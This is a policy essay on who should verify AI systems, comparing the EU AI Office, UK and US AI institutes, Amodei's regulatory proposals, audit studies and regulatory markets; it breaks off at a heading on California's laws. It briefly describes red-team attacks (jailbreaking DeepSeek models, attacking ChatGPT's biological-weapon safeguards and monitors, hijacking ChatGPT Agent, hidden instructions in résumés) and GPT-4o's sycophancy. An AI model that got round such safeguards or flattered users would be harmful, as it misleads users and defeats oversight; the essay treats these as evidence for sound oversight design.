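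Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Far more organisations could calculate impact ratios than could examine a frontier AI company from the inside. If only three or four can do that kind of examination, assigning them at random achieves little, and a regulator might do better to fund new auditors or hire testers itself.

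## What could a specialised AI agency do that others cannot?

A specialised AI agency has most to offer where a job needs both technical skill and legal power. Assigning auditors, repeating some of their work and punishing false reports all require a public body with legal powers. Governments could also ask the agency to test systems and write standards, but a university or a non-profit can do those jobs too.

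### Six jobs and what they require

| Job | What skilled people can do without legal power | What legal power adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing systems | Test products on sale and models with public weights | Tests of closed models when the company refuses access |
| Obtaining documents and access | Ask, and hope the company agrees | Penalties for refusing or for giving false information |
| Setting test standards | Write a good test and persuade companies to use it | A duty to take the test, or to pass it |
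| Supervising auditors | Train auditors and publish complaints about them | A ban on auditors who break the rules |
| Investigating incidents | Study public evidence and whatever the company provides | Access to logs and staff without the company's consent |
| Ordering changes or withdrawal | Publish a fault and hope for a response | A binding order |

Testing often needs no legal authority. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could run them on its own computers without permission. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A university with the same staff could have run the same tests on DeepSeek.

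Outsiders can write tests as well. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark that should help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of a partnership with the US centre. But someone also has to decide what score makes a system too dangerous, and that decision can keep a product off the market. Scale would be a poor choice to make that decision because Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025.

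An agency's legal power over auditors is mostly the power to decide who may do the work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a state bill as it stood in July 2026. Under the bill, a commission would write standards for AI audits and procedures for suspending auditors, for example over misleading reports or conflicts of interest. A professional association could expel an auditor for the same reasons, but the auditor could keep working.

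The Hugging Face attack shows the limits of relying on consent. An agency with legal powers could have investigated it for longer than METR and Redwood Research did and demanded the data they lacked, though it would still have needed people who could interpret that data.

Only a public authority can order a company to withdraw a product. Using this power also requires skill, because a mistaken order takes a useful product away from its users, and a court may overturn an order based on weak evidence.

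### Three existing bodies

The European Union, the UK and the US each have a public body that specialises in AI, but only the EU's can force companies to act.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The AI Act of 2024 | No law of its own; part of the science and technology department | Set up by the Commerce Department, not by a law |
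| Staff and money | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them on other work, such as promoting AI | More than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in 2025 | A small staff; up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 |
| Access to closed models | Can demand it | Needs the company's consent | Needs the company's consent |
| Power over companies | Fines, restrictions and withdrawal | None | None |
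| Work on systems in use | Can investigate models already on the market | Attacks the safeguards of products such as ChatGPT and reports the faults | Has found faults in ChatGPT's agent and tested Chinese models |

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office belongs to the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Under the AI Act, an investigation could have five steps:

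1. The scientific panel, a group of up to 60 outside experts, warns the office that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. The office can also act without a warning.
2. The office asks the developer for documents.
3. If the documents do not settle whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the model may pose a risk across the EU, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access, including to source code, and appoint outside experts to do the work.
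4. The Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.
5. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million.

A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine for that alone. No hired auditor or embedded evaluator has anything comparable.

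The office gets much of its technical skill from outside. Members of the scientific panel must be independent of AI developers. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, including tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The office can also run tests itself. Adan and colleagues use it as their example of a body that ran tests others had designed, as part of the joint tests by government AI institutes.

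It is unclear how firmly the office will use its powers. It could not impose fines until August 2026, more than five years after the Commission proposed the Act. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow this code, and that signatories can expect "increased trust". This saves effort, but a company could follow the code closely and still have a dangerous model if the code has missed something.

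The office's remit is also limited. It can examine systems such as ChatGPT, which a company builds on its own model, but a hiring tool that a vendor builds on another company's model is mostly the responsibility of national authorities.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute is the best example of what a public body can do with skill alone. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute's testers versions of the model without the usual refusals, let them switch off parts of the safeguards and showed them the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its software to fix some of them.

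This was much better access than an ordinary customer has, and the institute got it by being useful. But the institute could not require companies to grant access, so a company could withdraw it or never give it. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting the institute test them first, although leading companies had backed government testing at a summit in the UK five months earlier.

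### The US centre

CAISI's testers had a similar success in 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites for its user. According to OpenAI, the testers attacked the released product and found two new flaws. An attacker could combine these with a way of hijacking the agent to take over the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A voluntary arrangement can therefore work quickly when the company agrees that there is a problem.

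The centre has since become much less stable. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. By November the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

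CAISSI may still have skilled testers, but it now looks weak on two things that Adan and colleagues require of independent evaluators: freedom to publish and the security to continue over time. Because it isn't publishing its test results, it is also less useful to others, such as a hospital that could use them to choose a chatbot.

In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish or rename, but would not by itself give it power over companies. The administration has shown little interest in giving it such power. At the launch of the White House Accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports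 in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

### Can a public agency hire the right people?

AI companies pay far more than governments. In 2025 the UK institute advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 (then about $195,000), which was also roughly the pay ceiling for most US federal employees. Anthropic was advertising research scientist jobs with salaries starting at $315,000.

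Some experts accept the lower pay. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They may be drawn by the access, because few employers outside the large AI companies let people attack several companies' best models. A body that loses its access or its freedom to publish will find it harder to recruit, whatever it pays.

People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US centre, joined Anthropic in 2025. There is no sign that this affected her work in government, but an official who hopes for a job at an AI company has some reason not to offend it. A long ban on joining the industry would reduce this temptation but also put off many of the people an agency needs. A narrower rule could stop officials from working on cases involving a recent employer, or from lobbying their old colleagues after they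 leave.

The EU's panel partly gets around the shortage because an expert can advise the AI Office while keeping a university job. This works well for occasional investigations, but an agency that monitors products every week needs permanent staff.

### The case for an agency

The strongest argument for an agency is that it can examine companies that do not want to be examined. Other outsiders need a company's cooperation to see anything beyond the public product, so voluntary checks may miss the companies that most need checking.

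An agency can also look across the whole industry. When OpenAI discovered that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, it had good reason to fix its own model but no way to inspect its rivals' models. An agency could have demanded test results from every large chatbot company the following week. It could also collect incident reports from these companies and notice when several had the same problem.

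Testers may also need classified knowledge about weapons to judge whether a model would help someone build one. A public agency can employ people with security clearances, which most universities and audit firms cannot easily do.

Polls suggest that the public would accept a powerful regulator. In a UK survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. In a Gallup poll of Americans the same year, 80% chose keeping government rules for AI safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9% chose developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Neither poll question covered who should do the testing, so the answers support legal powers over AI but not necessarily a government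 laboratory.

### Amodei's comparison with aviation

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the most prominent recent proposals for government power over AI. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares frontier models to aircraft and recommends regulation modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release. Either an agency or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing.

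Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to Quartz (2026), fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Developers would have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and publish a review. However, the developer would apparently choose the evaluator, so the framework keeps one of the incentives that distorted audits in Gujarat.

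The FAA's record in aviation supports the proposal but also shows a risk. The FAA approves aircraft designs before they carry passengers, and it can ground aircraft already in use. But it left much of the safety approval of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft later than most other countries' regulators. A regulator with too little expertise may end up depending on the company it regulates, but only a body with public authority could have kept the planes on the ground.

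AI products also change more often than aircraft. The FAA approves a design that stays largely the same for years, whereas a developer may update a chatbot several times in a few months. An AI agency would have to decide which updates need a new test, so that it catches important changes without delaying minor fixes.

The proposal would do little for someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool, because discrimination is not one of the four dangers. When AI is used in fields such as medicine, Amodei worries more that regulators will delay progress than that they will miss risks. His agency would therefore check models for catastrophic dangers and leave most everyday systems to others.

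### The November outline and Anthropic's interest

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to build better AI, and the overall pace of development. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that companies would have to assess a frontier model as soon as they began training it or using it internally. The government could stop a training run as well as a release, and a qualified agency would judge whether a model's safeguards matched its abilities. Parekh likens this to a licence to train. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

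Other AI companies want a weaker regulator. Parekh notes that the plan OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published the same day gives no role to government. In June OpenAI had proposed a federal framework in which the US centre would test models but could not block them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that this framework was much more detailed about overriding state laws than about how to measure risks or who would assess them.

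Anthropic would benefit from some of these rules because it already does much of what they require, while new competitors would have to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race Amodei wanted to slow, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, agrees that AI needs regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

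Anthropic would also face real burdens. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an agency could stop its next model, fines would grow with its revenue, and Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would probably ask for something milder. Anthropic still has an interest in the outcome, so lawmakers have good reason to get the details, such as thresholds and fees, from someone else.

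### David Sacks and the cost to small firms

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small companies cannot, especially those that make many custom models for businesses.

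Fixed audit costs do take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit of a frontier company costs $300,000 to $600,000, which would be 3% to 6% of revenue for a firm that brings in $10 million and less than 0.01% for one that brings in $10 billion.

Whether small firms would have to pay depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's June proposal would exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, and that exemption should cover nearly all the custom models Sacks describes. A threshold based on abilities, as in the November outline, is less predictable because developers learn to build equally capable models more cheaply. In a few years, a small firm might reach a threshold that only the largest companies can reach today.

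Exempting every small model also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, because few safeguards may remain. An agency could test such models at public expense or charge developers according to their revenue. Either would remove much of the fixed cost for developers, so Sacks's objection is stronger against compulsory private audits than against a publicly funded tester.

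### Slowness and concentrated power

An agency may also be too slow. Amodei writes that regulators fail partly because they often lack the information to weigh drawbacks against benefits, and because a new technology's effects may become clear only when it is hard to control. Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own voluntary rules. Amodei says requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort, while the rules left out some of the biggest risks. Changing a law takes much longer than rewriting a company's rules.

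Lawmakers can reduce the problem by setting out the agency's powers and aims in the law and letting it update its tests. The EU does something similar with its code of practice. This makes the agency faster, but gives unelected officials more freedom to decide what the law means in practice. Those officials would need to publish their methods, give reasons for their decisions and let companies appeal to a court.

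Some critics think even a fast national agency would not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. An American agency cannot secure such an agreement, though its inspectors might help to verify compliance with it.

A government that can block AI models could use that power to reward friends and punish enemies. It could delay a model from a company that had criticised it, or demand changes to a chatbot's political answers. Amodei wants the law to confine the power to the four dangers and guard against favouritism. Such limits look necessary because the White House drew CAISI's staff closer to it without any change in the law. Even honest test results can be used politically. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, the commerce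 secretary presented them as proof of American dominance.

An agency that approves a model has a reason to play down later faults, since they may reveal its own mistake. American aviation deals with this by having the FAA approve and ground aircraft while a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can criticise the FAA in public. An AI agency could leave serious incidents to a separate investigator with its own budget and the right to publish its findings. That would require a second group of scarce experts, but the group could be small, and some members could join from universities for a single case.

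## Which verifier should do which check?

Governments decided long ago who should check aircraft, company accounts and radio equipment, and they chose differently for each. Stein and colleagues compared nine such arrangements to work out who should check advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, on the power grid and at defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

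They propose that a public body do more of the checking itself when mistakes could hurt many people and are hard to spot, and that private auditors do more when there are many routine tests to run.

### How the study scores an industry

Stein and colleagues rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors. They could not measure most of the factors directly, so they used stand-ins that anyone can look up.

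| Factor | Stand-in | Rating for cybersecurity at nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the risk | Length of the international technical standards, and the share still in draft | Medium: over 2,000 pages, less than half in draft |
| Harm to third parties | Likelihood and impact in the UK's National Risk Register | High: "catastrophic" |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are | Medium: inspections and simulations |
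| Sensitivity of information | Official secrecy rules | High: "restricted" |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index | High: 1,500 |
| Scarcity of skills | Typical salary | Medium: $122,000 |
| Public attention | Number of Google News results | High: 43 million |

The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of the companies' market shares, so it is high when a few companies dominate. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues assumed two companies with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each. The index is therefore 2 × 625 + 4 × 156.25 = 1,875, and anything above 1,000 counts as high.

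The paper defines an industry's criticality as the combination of its ratings for uncertainty, harm, cost and sensitivity. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the four ratings add up to between 4 and 12.

| Regime | Criticality | Steps in which the public body takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 10 | Developing the audit, collecting evidence, judging it |
| Aircraft | 10 | All three |
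| Medical software | 9 | All three |
| Cybersecurity on the power grid | 8 | Developing the audit |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 7 | All three |
| Cybersecurity at defence contractors | 7 | Two of the three |
| Radio devices | 7 | Developing the audit |
| Company accounts | 6 | Developing the audit |
| Credit ratings | 6 | Developing the audit |

Public bodies tend to be more involved where criticality is high, but not consistently. The power grid is rated more critical than the online platforms, yet its regulator does less. Stein and colleagues think market concentration explains part of this, since an agency can examine a few large platforms much more easily than thousands of radio devices.

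### Three steps to an answer for AI

The study turns this pattern into a procedure for governments:

1. **Criticality.** Decide how critical the audit is. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor whom a public body appoints. A company should choose its own auditor only if everyone understands the risks well and the test is standard.
2. **Efficiency.** Ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could get them fastest. If there are many audits and they involve few secrets, private firms can do them.
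3. **Suitable auditors.** Pick the kind of auditor that has the qualities the audit needs most.

The procedure doesn't give a single answer for AI as a whole, because Stein and colleagues were unsure about all four parts of AI's criticality. Their ratings allow a total from 6 to 12. At 6, AI would be about as critical as company accounts, and at 12 it would be more critical than a nuclear plant's cybersecurity.

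They therefore apply the procedure to each kind of audit separately. They want public bodies directly involved in tests that concern critical risks, need grey-box or white-box access and involve sensitive information. For example, a successful test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon might produce instructions that nobody should publish. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so an agency might be able to handle the number of tests. It could form a team of its own officials, outside experts and senior staff from the laboratory.

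Private auditors would examine a company's governance and most of its security, since other industries already have well-tested methods for both. They would also run standard black-box tests. A public body would accredit these auditors and penalise poor work.

Who does which check could change over time. In aviation and medicine, public bodies learned from doing audits, wrote clearer guidelines and later left more of the work to private auditors. Stein and colleagues warn that private auditors may not share what they learn, and want public bodies to have access to the auditors' information as well as the companies'.

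### Why the estimate is "hundreds" of staff

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a place the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of people for AI audits if the risks stay high and a few companies keep dominating. They counted the officials who audit each American industry or supervise its auditors, divided by the industry's revenue, and multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for the US generative AI industry in 2024.

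Aviation had about 1,820 such officials and $63 billion in revenue, or 29 officials per billion dollars. At that rate AI would need about 720 officials (the study's range is 600 to 900). The rate for medical devices suggests 100 to 200, and the rate for the power grid suggests 250 to 400. The rates for company accounts, credit ratings and radio devices, where private auditors do most of the work, suggest fewer than 30. Technical specialists make up 70% to 90% of the relevant medical device officials but at most 20% of those who oversee credit ratings.

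The highest estimate, 1,250 to 2,000 officials, comes from nuclear cybersecurity and is the least reliable. It is based on 36 officials divided by a guess at how much nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity, while the aviation estimate uses the revenue of aircraft makers. The arithmetic also looks wrong, because the study's figure of $0.36 billion for the nuclear market would give 100 officials per billion dollars and 2,500 for AI.

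Revenue is a poor guide to workload because a model doesn't take longer to test when more people pay for it. Stein and colleagues admit that the size of the industry may not match the demand for audits.

Eleven specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits estimated how many people it would take to audit one model. For a future with high criticality, their estimates include four demanding kinds of test that would each occupy 10 to 100 people for a month, for a total of 40 to 400 person-months per model. An agency that ran all four on ten models a year would need between 33 and 333 full-time staff, plus people to judge the results. A staff of hundreds is therefore plausible, but so is a few dozen. Staffing needs depend far more on the number of models and the depth of the tests than on the industry's revenue.

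### Does common practice show what works?

Stein and colleagues describe who does the auditing in nine industries, but acknowledge that they did not measure whether the audits work. They assume that a regime works better when its auditors suit the industry's conditions. That is reasonable, but a regime can last for decades without working. In Gujarat, for example, factories hired their own pollution auditors for years before anyone showed how many of the reports were false.

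The ratings are also rough, and one seems to be a mistake. Medical software gets a high rating for harm to third parties, but the risk register entry behind this rating is about accidents with dangerous goods. The register lists their impact as "limited" and their likelihood as 1% to 5%, which should count as low under the study's rules. With a low rating, medical software's criticality would fall from 9 to 7, the same as for radio devices. The two industries would then have very different regimes despite their equal criticality, which would weaken the pattern behind the whole procedure.

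The study also leaves out audits of products, such as hiring tools, and what happens after an audit. It focuses on legally required audits, so it barely covers uninvited investigations by journalists and academics, such as the COMPAS and *Gender Shades* audits.

### How the 737 MAX passed its checks

Aviation shares the highest criticality score in the study, and the FAA takes part in all three steps of the audit. The FAA still certified Boeing's 737 MAX, and two of those planes crashed within five months of each other.

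The FAA can appoint a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, while the manufacturer keeps paying them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that these employees were supposed to handle familiar, low-risk designs and leave anything new or critical to the FAA's engineers. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The results had looked excellent, with one passenger death on US airlines between 2010 and 2018.

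The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly and the pilots could not recover.

In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. During the same years the plane's flight control system MCAS grew from a fairly harmless system into a much more aggressive one, and the certification documents didn't fully reflect the changes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work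 on it independently.

Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about important safety issues and raised them inside the company, but didn't tell the FAA because no rule required them to. In an internal Boeing survey, 39% of employees in this role said they had experienced "undue pressure". The FAA office that supervised about 1,500 of them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. They still approved a dangerous plane, partly because the FAA's guidance didn't properly cover new technology in an old design.

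The House report, by Democratic staff, blames "regulatory capture". The international experts, however, point out that most aviation authorities delegate work to manufacturers, and they think this can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 2025. It has also let the company resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, so that more FAA inspectors can watch the planes being built.

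An AI agency would likewise need staff who understand what they are judging. It could let a laboratory run routine tests, but it would need to reconsider that decision whenever the system changed significantly. It would also need to require anyone testing on its behalf to report safety problems directly to it, and to protect them from retaliation by their employer.

The crashes also weaken the staffing estimate. Stein and colleagues use the FAA's staffing as a guide to how many people AI oversight would need, but the international experts thought a shortage of FAA staff may have left too few specialists working on the MAX. The study's figures show how many people governments employ, which may be fewer than the job requires.

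### A system built around outsiders

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, also studied audits in other industries but reached a different design. They care most about AI systems already in use and about the people those systems harm. Their system would work roughly like this:

1. People who think an AI system has harmed them report it to a national database.
2. A regulator uses the reports to decide which systems need an audit, and invites auditors to examine them.
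3. An oversight board accredits auditors, sets standards for their work and disciplines those who break the rules.
4. The regulator gets the auditors the access they need.
5. The auditors file their reports in a register, and at least a summary is available to the public or to approved readers.

Deborah Raji has suggested the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, as the regulator. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), she notes that it already has an incident database and legal powers to get information from companies.

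The US standards institute NIST already tests facial recognition programs through an interface that protects the companies' models. Its tests also show why outside researchers matter. For years NIST had the access it needed to measure differences between demographic groups but did not do so. After outside researchers raised the question in *Gender Shades*, NIST measured these differences and found that some programs misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

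Academics may prefer questions that are new to science over those that matter most to the people affected, so Raji and colleagues would also accredit public interest groups, law firms and journalists. They favour accreditation by a professional body over government licences. Studies of licensing for accountants, dentists and teachers mostly found little or no improvement in quality, and licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work. The evidence for training is better. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

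Two audits of hiring software show the problems the system is meant to prevent. The vendor Pymetrics helped decide which questions its auditors would ask. HireVue, which sells software for job interviews, commissioned an audit that covered the documents for only one of its assessments. The audit did not independently test HireVue's data or models, and anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

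### The problem with relying on complaints

Complaints can be useful evidence. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results. But some groups complain less than others. Residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report problems with their streets.

Suppose one hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people and 2% of them complain, while another wrongly rejects 3,000 and 0.5% complain. The regulator receives 20 complaints about the first tool and 15 about the second, so it investigates the first, even though the second wrongly rejected three times as many people. Raji and colleagues want the reporting system to adjust for differences in how often people complain and to seek out reports from minorities.

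The problem is more basic in hiring, where rejected applicants may not know a computer scored them. Raji and colleagues want companies to disclose which AI products they use. Even with disclosure, an applicant who sees only their own rejection can't tell whether the tool favours men. A regulator could get round this by also checking some tools chosen at random, and the results would help it estimate how much harm goes unreported.

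### Dividing the work on a hiring tool

Neither study works through a case like the résumé-scoring tool and its five checks, but their reasoning suggests the following division.

| Check | Develops the test | Collects the evidence | Judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between groups | The agency that enforces employment law | An auditor assigned by a public body, from records that the vendor and employers must keep; researchers, with invented applicants | The auditor reports the gap; the agency decides whether it is illegal |
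| The vendor's claims | Accredited auditors, together with employers | An auditor hired by the employers who use the tool | The same auditor |
| Security | Security specialists, using existing standards | A security firm; independent researchers | The security firm; the data protection regulator after a leak |
| Procedures | The data protection regulator | An accredited private auditor | The auditor, with the regulator repeating a sample |
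| Dangerous abilities | The specialised AI agency, with outside researchers | The agency or evaluators it appoints, working at the laboratory | The agency |

**Differences between groups.** An agency should choose the measure and the acceptable gap, since that choice can decide the outcome. Private auditors can do the calculation, because it is simple and thousands of employers may need it. The vendor should not choose the auditor, given how hired auditors behaved in Gujarat. Researchers can send in matched résumés without anyone's permission, and the agency can compare their results with the official records.

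Employers can reasonably choose and pay the auditor who checks a vendor's claims about a hiring tool. They want to know whether the tool finds good staff, so they have less reason than the vendor to want a flattering report. They also hold the best evidence, since only they know how the people they hired turned out. Several customers of the same vendor could share the cost. This arrangement would work much less well for the discrimination check, because an employer can be happy with a tool that is unfair to applicants.

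**Security.** Stein and colleagues would leave most security audits to private firms, and that makes sense here. But two outsiders found McHire's weak password, so the vendor should also have to accept reports from independent researchers and offer them a safe harbour.

The UK's data protection regulator has shown that a public body can check vendors' procedures well. It probably could not visit every vendor every year, so private auditors could do the routine visits while the regulator repeated some of them and followed up complaints.

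A single check for dangerous abilities at the laboratory can cover every product that uses the same version of the model. The check needs deep access, involves sensitive information and has no settled method, so it meets all of Stein and colleagues' conditions for direct public involvement. Outside researchers can still help develop the tests using models whose weights are public.

The vendor, too, should test for group differences before each update, because no outsider can respond as quickly. It should also have to tell the auditor about important changes, such as a new underlying model or a new kind of job.

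When verifiers divide the work, they can miss problems that involve more than one part of the system. The international experts found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function, and that the fragmented documents made it hard to tell whether the system met the rules. The same could happen with a hiring tool. Suppose the vendor blocks hidden instructions by deleting unusual text from résumés, and this also deletes many applicants' explanations of career breaks. The security firm would report an improvement, while the discrimination auditor might have tested only the earlier version. Someone needs to read all the reports and look for such conflicts. For a hiring tool, the employment agency is a sensible choice, though it may need technical help.

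### Where the two designs disagree

Both studies recommend that a public body oversee private auditors, and that auditors have guaranteed access and fewer conflicts of interest. They disagree mainly about what should trigger an audit, who should be allowed to do it and how much a government can do itself.

Stein and colleagues' method would probably give discrimination in hiring a low rating for harm to third parties. The method uses a register of national emergencies as a proxy for that harm, and it gives a low rating to any industry that doesn't appear there. Thousands of unfair rejections spread over many employers would not look like an emergency. Under Raji and colleagues' system, the same rejections could become a priority if enough people reported them.

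Regulators have to choose which models to test for dangerous abilities by how severe the risk is, because they can't wait for complaints. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the first report of harm may come after a disaster. Complaints and random selection suit everyday systems better, because there are too many to examine each one closely and most of the harm comes in small amounts.

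Who should be allowed to audit also depends on the check. Raji and colleagues make a strong case for including journalists and campaign groups in tests of discrimination, where a wider range of questions is valuable and a leak would do limited damage. Few of those groups could test whether a model can help with weapons, and giving many of them access to its weights would increase the risk of theft. Outsiders should still be able to see what the agency looks for in weapons tests and point out what it has missed, as they did with NIST.

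Raji and colleagues thought in 2022 that a fully public inspection system was unlikely any time soon because agencies lacked the staff and expertise. Stein and colleagues think governments can build that capacity for the most critical tests. Both could be right, since testing a few laboratories' models takes far fewer people than inspecting every employer's software. A government with only 50 specialists would do best to have most of them test the leading models for dangerous abilities and the rest re-check private auditors' work on everyday systems.

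## How do new US laws put private verifiers under public supervision?

A government that leaves routine checks to private auditors has to decide which auditors to trust and how to deal with the bad ones. California and Illinois passed laws about this in 2026, Virginia's legislature ordered a study, and two members of Congress drafted a national scheme. All of these except the Illinois law involve independent verification organisations (IVOs), which assess AI with a government's approval.

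### The idea of a regulatory market

The schemes resemble a proposal that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first made in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A longer version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), argues that governments struggle to turn broad aims into technical rules for a technology that changes so quickly. Industry standards bodies have the technical skill, but voters cannot hold them to account.

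Most of the experts who write standards for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) work for companies that will use them, and readers have to buy the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards. Leaving standards to engineers did not matter much for steamboat boilers in the 1830s, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But people disagree about what makes hiring unfair, and ISO has still published a technical report on bias in AI.

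They propose a market with five steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars or no unjustified gaps between groups in hiring.
2. Private organisations work out ways to achieve that outcome and apply for a licence to regulate.
3. Every company in the field has to choose a licensed private regulator and pay for its services.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients and monitors them. If the government allows it, the regulator can also fine them.
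5. The government measures the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

Companies can switch regulators, so regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The threat of losing their licences should stop them from competing on leniency. Suppose the government accepts that 5% of hiring tools will break its limit on gaps between groups. If it tests 100 tools from each regulator's clients and finds three failures at one regulator and 15 at a cheaper one, the cheaper regulator would risk losing its licence.

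This depends on the government having enough technical skill to measure outcomes. It also requires several regulators in each field, because the government cannot credibly threaten to close the only one. Hadfield and Clark suggest that the government might limit each regulator's market share.

The threat of losing a licence is much weaker when the harm is rare. If a lenient regulator's clients ran a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe each year, they would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. The government would then see the same clean record that a strict regulator would produce. To tell the two apart, it would have to test the AI systems or the regulator's methods. Hadfield and Clark suggest something like this for drones, where officials could check a regulator's security procedures by trying to break into the software.

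### What California's two laws require

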